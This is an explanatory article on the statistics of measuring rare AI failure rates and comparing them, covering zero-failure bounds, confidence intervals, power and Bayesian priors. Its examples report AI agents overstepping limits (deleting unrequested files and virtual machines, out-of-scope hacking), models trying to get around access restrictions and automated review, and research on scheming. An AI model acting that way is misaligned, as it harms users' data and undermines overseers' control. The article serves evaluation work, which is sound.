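# Statistical power and sample size for estimating rare AI failure rates and ratios between them

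## Failure rates, trials and statistical power

Developers and outside evaluators measure how often an AI system fails by running it many times and counting the failures. A trial is one run of the system on one prompt or task. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, marks each trial as a failure or not. The failure rate, written p, is the probability that a trial drawn from a stated population of prompts and settings ends in failure. If p is near one half, a hundred trials are enough to estimate it to within about ten percentage points. If p is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, a hundred trials will most likely contain no failures. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a stated size, and it is often very low when failures are rare.

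Rare failures matter because people use AI systems so often. At ten million uses a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 gives an expected 10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100 failures a day, or 36,500 a year. A developer who ran 10,000 trials before release would still have had a 90% chance of seeing none. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem and adds that plain repeated sampling is a highly inefficient way to measure such rates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes low-probability events under large-scale use as "eventual certainties". This is close to literally true, since even a failure rate of 1 in ten million would produce at least one failure on 63% of days with the same traffic.

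### A hypothetical coding agent

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software for a user, deletes a file nobody asked it to touch in 1 of every 1,000 trials. Suppose also that its developer suspects a deadline in the prompt ("this has to ship by noon") doubles that rate. The deadline is a condition, meaning a feature of the prompt or setting that may change the failure rate. The rate ratio is the failure rate with the condition divided by the rate without it. In this example, a ratio of 2 would mean 2 deletions per 1,000 trials with the deadline and 1 without it.

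The numbers are realistic, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on 54,218 past coding tasks from the company's staff. OpenAI held each conversation fixed up to the last turn and had two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each write that turn using simulated tools. An automated monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It raised 73 flags for Sol (0.135%) and 34 for Astra (0.063%), a rate ratio of about 2.1. This test varied the model rather than a line in the prompt, but the statistical problem is much the same.

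Prompts can also affect how far an agent oversteps what a user has authorized. In its earlier system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI described a user who had authorized an agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them and ran a destructive cleanup on three others instead. OpenAI had noticed that this kind of overreach could be more pronounced when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) stressed persistence, but it gave no ratio for that condition.

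### What a failure rate refers to

An AI system's failure rate depends on the population of prompts, the model version, the sampling settings and the grading rule. Changing any one of these can change the rate substantially.

GPT-6 Astra shows how far. In one evaluation OpenAI planted decoy targets around very hard hacking problems, and the model attacked none of them. In another, each run began just after the model had hit an access barrier or a warning, and in 19% of runs at the highest reasoning effort it tried to get around the restriction. The coding simulation gave 0.063%. None of these figures contradicts the others, and OpenAI cautioned that the zero does not establish that the model would respect limits elsewhere. The grading rule matters as much as the prompts. In the coding simulation, the monitor put 13.62% of Astra's tasks at severity 1 or 2 on a scale that runs to 4, which is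 roughly two hundred times the share at severity 3 or above. A developer who asks "how often does it misbehave?" could truthfully hear either number. (Graders also make mistakes, which distort a rate even when the rule is clear.)

The population needs the same care. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates a system's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The wider accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of those questions, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly across the wider universe. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, bases its framework on the wider accuracy and treats the test questions as a random sample from an unseen "super-population". For rare failures,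 the rate across the wider population is nearly always the one that matters. The coding agent's developer wants to know how often it will fail on the prompts that users write next month, and the thousand test prompts are of interest only as a sample of those.

Temperature controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words. Setting it to zero does not make a test fully repeatable. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that outputs still vary at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. The guide therefore recommends recording the provider along with the model version, prompts and scoring. Miller objects to using temperature zero because it changes the behavior under study. In the simplest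 case, a one-word answer, it turns any probability below one half into zero. A 1-in-1,000 failure of that sort would not appear in the test but could still occur in a product that runs at a higher temperature.

An agent's permissions are also settings. Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the user gave the agent full access with no sandbox, and the model tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary one, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This account helps identify the cause but does not give a failure rate, because nobody has said how many runs took place under those settings.

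### How failure counts vary

Assume for now that trials are independent and that each fails with the same probability p. (Trials that share a prompt break the assumption.) The number of failures X in n trials then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. When n is large and p is small, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer with less work:

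P(X = k) ≈ e^(−np) · (np)^k / k!

The Poisson formula's only input is the expected number of failures, np, so that number determines how much a tester can learn. A rate of 1 in 1,000 over 1,000 trials, for example, produces practically the same spread of counts as a rate of 1 in a million over a million trials. The approximation is very good at these sizes. For the coding agent, the binomial formula gives a 36.77% chance of no deletions in 1,000 trials, and the Poisson formula gives 36.79%.

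| Deletions in 1,000 trials | No deadline (np = 1) | Deadline, if it doubles the rate (np = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 27.1% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 27.1% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 18.0% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | 14.3% |

The two columns overlap heavily, so a count of two deletions could easily come from either one. If a developer runs 1,000 trials with the deadline and 1,000 without, the deadline trials will contain no more deletions than the others in 39% of such experiments, even though the deadline doubles the rate.

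### Confidence intervals

A tester counts failures to estimate the true failure rate. A confidence interval is a range of rates computed from the data by a method whose intervals contain the true rate in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. The 95% is not the probability that one particular interval contains the true rate.

Say the developer observes one deletion in 1,000 trials. The exact two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end, runs from 0.025 to 5.6 deletions per 1,000. Someone who cares only whether the rate is too high can allow the whole 5% risk at the upper end, which gives a one-sided upper limit of 4.7 per 1,000. An "upper bound" on a failure rate usually means this one-sided 95% limit.

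The textbook formula for a confidence interval is unreliable when failures are rare. Miller recommends reporting the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where for yes-or-no outcomes the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, with the observed rate in place of p. This works well for a benchmark on which models score 65%. But with one failure in 1,000 trials, it gives an interval from −0.96 to 2.96 failures per 1,000, and a failure rate can't be negative. With no failures, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the failure rate is certain to be zero. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which for rare events requires many failures, not just many trials.

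### False positives, false negatives and power

To test whether the deadline matters, a statistician starts from the null hypothesis that it makes no difference and asks how surprising the data would be if that were true. A false positive means finding an effect that doesn't exist. The significance level is the risk of a false positive that the tester accepts in advance. By convention it is 5%, but testers can choose another level. For some comparisons in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI used 10% and did not correct for testing many categories at once. At that level, ten comparisons in which nothing had changed could produce one false positive on average.

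A false negative is a failure to detect an effect that exists, and power is the probability of avoiding one. Power rises with the number of trials and the size of the true effect, and falls as the tester demands stronger evidence. Researchers often treat 80% as the minimum. In the coding example, with 1,000 trials in each condition, the smallest difference that can reach significance at the two-sided 5% level by an exact test is six deletions against none. If the deadline doubles the rate, fewer than one experiment in a hundred will reach significance, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be almost no evidence that deadlines are harmless. OpenAI's comparison of Sol and Astra had 54 times as many tasks per model. If the tasks are independent, two equally safe models would show a gap as wide as 73 to 34 in fewer than one in a thousand such comparisons.

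Low power also makes statistically significant results more likely to exaggerate an effect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, A and B, where 65% of people prefer B. A test with 100 people detects this preference more than 80% of the time, but a test with 25 people detects it only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, at least 18 (72%) must prefer B for the result to be significant, so every significant result in B's favor overstates the true 65%. Statisticians call this exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error.

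Power analysis can also start from a fixed number of trials and give the smallest true effect that the design would detect with the stated power, called the minimum detectable effect. In a worked example by Miller, about 969 questions suffice to detect a difference of 3 percentage points between two models with 80% power. In the coding example, the deadline changes the failure rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Miller's figure can't simply be scaled to that difference, because rare failures vary much less from trial to trial than benchmark scores do, but a benchmark of ordinary size is plainly too small to detect it reliably. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use power analysis to choose the number of test items where they can.

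### Bounding, estimating and comparing

The number of trials a tester needs depends on what the trials are for, and people often confuse three different tasks.

Bounding a rate means showing that it is below some threshold, such as that the coding agent deletes files in fewer than 1 of 100 trials. This is usually the task that needs the fewest trials, because a long enough run without failures is sufficient. The rule of three converts the length of that run into a bound. However, the number of trials is small only if the true rate is well below the threshold. An agent that fails once in 1,000 trials will not easily pass a test meant to show that it fails less than once in 900.

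To estimate a failure rate even roughly, a tester has to wait for failures, and in the coding example each one takes 1,000 trials on average. The single deletion above gave an interval whose upper bound was more than 200 times its lower bound. More trials without a failure would have lowered both bounds but barely changed their ratio, so the tester needs more failures to reduce that ratio substantially.

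Comparing two rates takes even more trials than estimating one, at least when the ratio between them is modest, because both estimates have errors that affect the comparison. An estimate that is off by 40% may be good enough for planning, but errors of that size can reverse a comparison. If the true failure rates are 1 per 1,000 without a deadline and 2 per 1,000 with one, and the tester overestimates the first by 40% and underestimates the second by 40%, the estimates are 1.4 and 1.2 per 1,000, and the deadline appears to make the agent safer.

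Large ratios are easier to detect than small ones. In tests reported in the GPT-6 Astra card, the UK AI Security Institute gave the model simulated hacking challenges. It found out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether internet access was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. About 500 runs per condition were plenty to detect this difference, because the ratio was about 30 and the failure was not rare in the first condition. A doubling from 1 to 2 failures per 1,000 trials is much harder to detect. It adds an average of one failure per 1,000 trials, and two sets of 1,000 trials under identical conditions differ by at least that much more often than not.

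## What a run with no failures shows

A test for a rare failure often produces no failures, and the useful result is then an upper bound on the failure rate.

### The rule of three

With k = 0, the binomial formula reduces to (1 − p)^n, which is the probability of a clean run of n independent trials. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

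(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the coding agent completed 1,000 trials without deleting a file, the upper bound on its deletion rate would be about 3 per 1,000. The exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is 2.99 per 1,000. The approximation is poor only for short runs. With 20 trials and no failures, it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%.

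Solving the same equation for n gives the number of trials without a failure needed to rule out a given failure rate p with 95% confidence: n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), rounded up. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

| Rate to rule out | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
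| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, while going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 50% more. At 99% the bound is 4.61/n instead of 3/n, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 3.69/n. The same clean run can therefore give different bounds, and readers need to know the confidence level to compare them. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009), an industrial quality-control standard, repeats a suggestion to report the bounds at 50%, 90%, 95% and 99% confidence together. For 1,000 clean trials these are 0.7, 2.3, 3.0 and 4.6 failures per 1,000.

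A finite run with no failures can show that the failure rate p is below some small number, but never that p equals zero (Chang, 2026, *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*). Even with a fixed batch of 1,000 items, an inspector who wants 95% confidence that none are bad has to check 950 of them and find no bad ones, according to ASTM's formula. Nobody can check a comparable share of the prompts that users will write next month.

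### The chance that a good system passes

The numbers in the table protect against accepting a bad system, but they don't ensure that a good one passes. In their 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli call the risk of accepting a bad system the consumer's risk and the risk of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. Zero-failure tests keep the consumer's risk low by allowing a higher producer's risk.

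Suppose a developer wants to show that a failure rate is below p₀, runs about 3/p₀ trials, and accepts the system only if none fails. If the true rate is p₀/2, the expected number of failures is 1.5, and the system passes only e^(−1.5) ≈ 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, the system needs a true rate of about p₀/13, at which the expected number of failures is 0.22.

To show that the coding agent deletes files in fewer than 1 of 100 trials, its developer needs 299 trials with no deletions. The agent's true rate is 1 in 1,000, a tenth of that threshold, yet its chance of passing is only 0.999^299 ≈ 74%.

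A developer can improve these odds by running more trials and allowing a few failures. The upper bound after k failures is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. The Poisson formula gives a bound of 4.74/n after one failure, 6.30/n after two and 7.75/n after three.

| Failures allowed | Trials to bound the rate at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | True rate that passes 80% of the time |
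|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 1 in 13,400 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 1 in 5,750 |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% | 1 in 4,100 |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 46% | 1 in 3,380 |

For the coding agent and the 1-in-100 threshold, allowing one failure raises the required number of trials from 299 to 473 and the agent's chance of passing from 74% to 92%. This is probably worthwhile if trials are easy to run.

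The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures before starting. Someone who restarts the count after every failure, and stops at the first clean run of 2,995, will eventually pass any system that ever succeeds. If the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance of passing within three attempts is 14%. For testers who want to decide as they go, Chang points to confidence sequences, which give an interval after each trial. With the stated confidence, all the intervals contain the true rate. A tester can stop at any point without invalidating the result, but the interval at that point is wider than one for a fixed number of trials.

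### What a prior contributes

The bounds so far use only the test results. A Bayesian analysis also uses a prior, a probability distribution that describes someone's beliefs about the failure rate before the test. Combining the prior with the test results gives a posterior distribution, and the 95% bound is the rate with 95% of the posterior below it.

The beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a convenient family of priors for failure counts. After n trials with no failures, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a, b + n). Roughly, a acts like the number of failures already seen, and b like the number of successes.

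The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. It gives a Bayesian bound of almost exactly 3/n, which matches the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is another standard choice when little is known in advance, and it gives about 1.92/n. After 1,000 trials with no failures, two analysts could therefore report bounds of 2.99 and 1.92 per 1,000 from the same data because they chose different priors.

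The difference comes entirely from the priors. Before any test, the uniform prior gives a 0.1% chance that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the Jeffreys prior gives 2%. Neither reflects a realistic belief about a coding agent. A system whose true rate was exactly the Jeffreys bound of 1.92/n would have no failures about 15% of the time, so that bound is a weaker guarantee than the rule of three, even though both are called 95% bounds.

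A stronger prior can supply most of the evidence for a low failure rate. Suppose an analyst wants to claim a rate below 1 in 100,000 after only 1,000 clean trials. The claim requires 299,572 clean trials, so the prior has to be worth the other 298,572, and the test supplies only about 0.3% of the evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, studied the same problem for software that runs continuously. With a flat prior on the failure rate, a program that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has probability t₀/(t₀ + t) of running another t hours without one. This is one half when t equals t₀, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one.

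They then asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program had a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. One prior that works already gives the program a 45.8% chance before the test. The test raises this to 50%, so nearly all of the observer's final confidence comes from the prior.

### How far a clean run should move a belief

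The likelihood ratio measures what the test itself contributes, whatever the prior. Suppose the choice is between a worrying failure rate p₁ and an acceptable one p₀. A clean run has probability (1 − p₁)^n under the first and (1 − p₀)^n under the second. Dividing one by the other gives

[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^n

By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of the worrying rate after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio near 1 means that the test did little to distinguish the two rates. When both rates are small, the ratio is approximately e^(−n(p₁ − p₀)), so it depends only on n(p₁ − p₀), the number of additional failures expected under the worrying rate.

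Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the formula to a run with no failures in 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. Kaur compares each rate with half that rate because developers often report that a new model has halved a problem.

- For 1% against 0.5%, the ratio is (0.99/0.995)^520 ≈ 0.073. Someone who began at even odds should now put the chance of the higher rate at 7%.
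- For 0.1% against 0.05%, the ratio is (0.999/0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77. The same person should go from 50% to only 44%.

If the failure rate were 1%, the tester would have expected about five failures, so seeing none is surprising. At 0.1%, the tester would have expected about half a failure, so a clean run was likely at either that rate or half of it. A clean run is weaker evidence when failures are rarer, and those are usually the failures for which developers most want it to count. Shifting the odds tenfold from a given rate to half that rate takes 458 clean trials at 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%.

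The size of the shift needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator should require a ratio of 1 in 100, which takes 915 clean trials at 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that has one failure. When the possible failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure in 520 trials is the stronger evidence. It multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean run divides them by 1.3. When the rates are 1% and 0.5%, Kaur finds that the clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because here both results favor the lower rate. One failure in 520 favors it by about 7 to 1, since a system that failed 1% of the time would probably have failed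 more than once.

The rates in the formula depend on the test as well as the system, so a clean result can be far more informative when the test is better at finding failures. As an illustration, suppose a campaign by skilled attackers would draw out a failure from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One campaign that finds nothing then gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 1 in 9. If ordinary prompts cause failures at rates of 0.1% in an unsafe model and 0.05% in an acceptable one, it would take about 4,400 of them without a failure to reach the same ratio. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is 0.67, which is much weaker evidence. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, a laboratory has to run the campaign on a model known to have the flaw, and Kaur says that almost no laboratory reports the result. Each campaign also counts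 as one trial, however many prompts the attackers send, because they choose each prompt after seeing the last answer.

### Zero failures in published reports

A developer's report of zero failures can be converted into an upper bound on the failure rate only if the number of trials is known. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues on training models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden aims. The study reported no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained this way. If the runs were independent, the upper bound is about 0.11%, or 1 in 935. The bound would be higher if the runs repeated the same prompts.

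Another of their examples is the GPT-6 Astra system card, which reports that the model tried to get around an automatic review in 0.0% of samples. Without the number of samples, that percentage is not enough to calculate an upper bound on the true rate. Zero in 100 samples would give a bound of about 3%, and zero in 10,000 about 0.03%. Missing counts are common. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials for a yes-or-no harm.

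A clean result can still be good evidence of improvement. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra described a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when a task is very hard or impossible. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra never did. Five independent clean runs would be enough to show that Astra's rate is below 48%, since a model with that rate would have no failures in five runs only about 4% of the time (0.52^5). Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 clean runs. A small test could therefore establish that Astra is much better than Sol on this behavior without ruling out a failure rate that would matter in a widely used product.

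If neither model fails during a test, the test can't show which one fails less often. Reichherzer and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and a version fine-tuned to write more secure code. The task was to compare two secret tokens without leaking information through the running time, and a plain equality check counted as a failure. Two thousand runs of each model typically produced no failures. That puts an upper bound of 0.15% on each failure rate, but it doesn't show whether the fine-tuning helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs in total to show that the fine-tuned model failed less often.

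### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

The oldest form of this problem comes from aviation, where a common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini thought this reasonable, since it implies roughly a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But under their flat prior, a program must run for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failing to have an even chance of running a billion more without failure. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years.

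Both papers examine ways around this. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this for an experimental program whose failure rate had fallen as programmers removed six faults. If the fitted trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest take longer and longer to find.

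Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts, because some inputs are hard for everybody. The tester would have to measure the rate of shared failures directly, which is as hard as measuring the original rate.

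These arguments apply only in part to AI systems. Flight software has to run in something like real time, but a language model's failures are counted per trial, and a developer can run many trials at once. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to check. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier paper and agreed that cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests feasible. They denied having set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, and said the limit depends on how much testing is feasible for a given claim and level of confidence. They added that in very long tests, the main doubt becomes whether the test setup and the judge of each result are trustworthy. Showing that an AI system fails less than once in a million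 trials takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and a grader has to judge all of them correctly.

The main reply to the pessimists is that testing doesn't have to be the only evidence of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Other evidence might come from similar products, the development process or mathematical proofs about the design. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in principle that such evidence could help, but expected the gain to be modest. If a development method has met its target ten times out of ten, a uniform prior on its success rate gives an 11/12 probability that it will succeed next time. The remaining 8% chance of missing the target is far too high to support a claim of one failure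 in a billion.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how to combine such evidence with a clean run without inventing a full prior. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method uses whichever prior gives the worst prediction while still fitting those beliefs. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before testing, that a system fails at most once in 10,000 trials, and has no view about the remaining 10%. The chance of 1,000 trials without a failure is then at least 81%. After a clean run of 1,000, the paper's formula gives a minimum of 88% for the *next* 1,000. A uniform prior would give about 50% after the same run.

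In the worst case after the test, the remaining 10% of the prior sits at a rate of about 0.8 failures per 1,000. A system with that rate fails often enough to matter but still has a fair chance of passing the test. More clean trials raise the guaranteed minimum, but never above 90.5%, because the assessor's stated beliefs always allow for a rate of 1 in 10,000, and a system with that rate gets through 1,000 trials only 90.5% of the time. To claim more, the assessor needs better prior evidence.

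This calculation also assumes independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that, when the other evidence is weak, a cautious assessor can become *less* confident as the clean run gets longer. If successes tend to come in streaks, even an unreliable system can produce a very long clean run, so such a run may be a sign of dependence between the tests.

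A developer can also design the system so that the software doesn't need such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which a safety analysis could never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that need a lower failure rate then have to rely on separate safeguards. The coding agent's developer could do something similar with backups. If the agent deletes a file in 1 of 1,000 trials and the backup fails to restore 1 file in 1,000, a permanent loss occurs about once in a million trials, and the developer can check each part with thousands of trials instead of millions. This works only if the two failures are independent, which they aren't if the agent can also delete the folder that holds the backup.

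## How many failures a usable estimate needs

When a test does produce failures, the precision of the estimated rate depends on how many there are.

### Relative precision

When p is small, the number of failures in n independent trials has mean np and a standard deviation of about √(np). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative standard error, the typical error as a share of the rate:

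√(np)/np = 1/√(np) ≈ 1/√k

With k observed failures, the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 1/√k. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times that, so a relative margin of ±r takes roughly (1.96/r)² failures.

| 95% margin of error | Failures | Trials at 1 in 1,000 | Trials at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±100% | 4 | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| ±50% | 15 | 15,000 | 1.5 million |
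| ±20% | 96 | 96,000 | 9.6 million |
| ±10% | 384 | 384,000 | 38 million |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many failures. When the count is small, the margin is wider above the estimate than below it. For example, 15 deletions in 15,000 trials give an estimate of 1 per 1,000 and an exact interval of 0.56 to 1.65 per 1,000, which runs from 44% below the estimate to 65% above it.

An estimate from a large number of trials can therefore still be imprecise. OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks produced 34 flags for GPT-6 Astra, which gives a margin of about ±34%. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane made the same point about blood cells in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945). In a count of 1,000 cells, a type that makes up 20% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, and a type that makes up 1% has a standard error of 0.31 points. Haldane called the 20% estimate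 needlessly precise for many purposes, while the 1% estimate could not be told apart from an estimate of 2%.

### Choosing an interval for a small count

The textbook interval of ±1.96 standard errors can extend below zero or have no width, and it misses the true rate much more often than 5% of the time. If the coding agent's true deletion rate is 1 per 1,000, the "95%" interval from a 1,000-trial test contains that rate only 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of such tests have no deletions and so give an interval of zero width at zero.

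Adding trials doesn't steadily improve the interval's coverage, which is the chance that it contains the true rate. For a true rate of 1 in 200, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) report in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. One failure in n trials gives an upper limit of about 2.96/n, which is just above 1 in 200 at 591 trials and just below it at 592. At 592 trials, the interval therefore misses the true rate whenever there is exactly one failure, which happens in about 15% of tests. Many textbooks allow this interval once the expected number of failures reaches 5, but coverage can still be as low as 87% at that point.

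Three other intervals work better for small counts:

- The Wilson interval contains every rate p that satisfies |k/n − p| ≤ 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error comes from the candidate rate p instead of the observed rate, so it doesn't vanish when k = 0.
- The Clopper–Pearson interval is the exact interval from the earlier examples. Its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would.
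- The Jeffreys interval is the middle 95% of the posterior distribution under the Jeffreys prior, which is Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½).

Suppose the developer sees two deletions in 1,000 trials. The last two columns give each method's coverage over 1,000 trials at the agent's two possible rates.

| Method | Interval for 2 in 1,000 (per 1,000) | Coverage at 1 per 1,000 | Coverage at 2 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
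| Textbook | −0.77 to 4.77 | 63% | 86% |
| Wilson | 0.55 to 7.26 | 92% | 95% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.24 to 7.21 | 98% | 98% |
| Jeffreys | 0.42 to 6.40 | 98% | 98% |

The three alternatives roughly agree on the upper limit but differ by a factor of two on the lower one. The Wilson interval is least reliable when the rate is very low. After one failure in 1,000 trials its lower limit is 0.18 per 1,000, so if the true rate is just below that, coverage falls to 84%. Clopper–Pearson coverage never falls below 95%. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and recommend it only to people who insist on that guarantee. A developer making a safety claim probably should insist on it, and in this example doing so only raises the upper limit from 6.4 to 7.2 per 1,000. For planning the next test, the Jeffreys interval is fine.

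Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated AI evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior stayed close to their stated levels, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide.

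The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also did badly. It handles rare failures poorly because resampling a run with no failures can only produce more runs with no failures. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran further simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 items and also warns against bootstrap intervals.

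In the full title of their paper, Bowyer and colleagues warn against using the textbook formula with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", though they deny that any fixed cutoff exists. A few hundred is far too few for rare failures. Only about 1% of their simulated systems had failure rates below 1 in 100, so the 92.5% average is weak evidence about such systems. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the textbook interval from 100 trials contains the true rate just 9.5% of the time.

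### Running until enough failures occur

A developer who wants a margin of ±20% needs about 96 failures, but can't convert that into a number of trials without already knowing the rate. Haldane's solution was to fix the number of failures instead. The tester chooses k, runs trials until the k-th failure, and notes the total number of trials N. This is called inverse sampling, and the estimate is

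(k − 1)/(N − 1)

The obvious estimate, k/N, is too high on average because the run always ends on a failure. Leaving out that last trial removes the bias, as Haldane (1945) proved in *On a method of estimating frequencies*. If the coding agent's tenth deletion comes on trial 9,001, the estimate is 9/9,000, or 1 per 1,000.

When testing stops at the kth failure, the relative precision of the estimate is almost independent of the failure rate. Mendo and Hernando (2010), in *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling*, cite a proof that the root-mean-square relative error is below 1/√(k − 2) for any failure rate, provided k is at least 3. Stopping at 27 failures keeps this error below 20%, and stopping at 102 keeps it below 10%.

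Some testers want a guarantee that the estimate will be within a given factor of the truth, whatever the rate. Mendo and Hernando show that 17 failures are enough for a factor of 1.5 with 90% confidence, and that no estimate based on inverse sampling can do it with fewer. *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) gives a simple formula for a relative error below β with confidence 1 − δ. The tester stops when the number of failures exceeds

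(1 + β)·ln(2/δ) / [(1 + β)·ln(1 + β) − β]

At 95% confidence, the formula gives 52 failures for ±50% and 236 for ±20%. These numbers are much larger than the 15 and 96 in the first table, partly because it gives a number that is always sufficient, not the smallest sufficient number.

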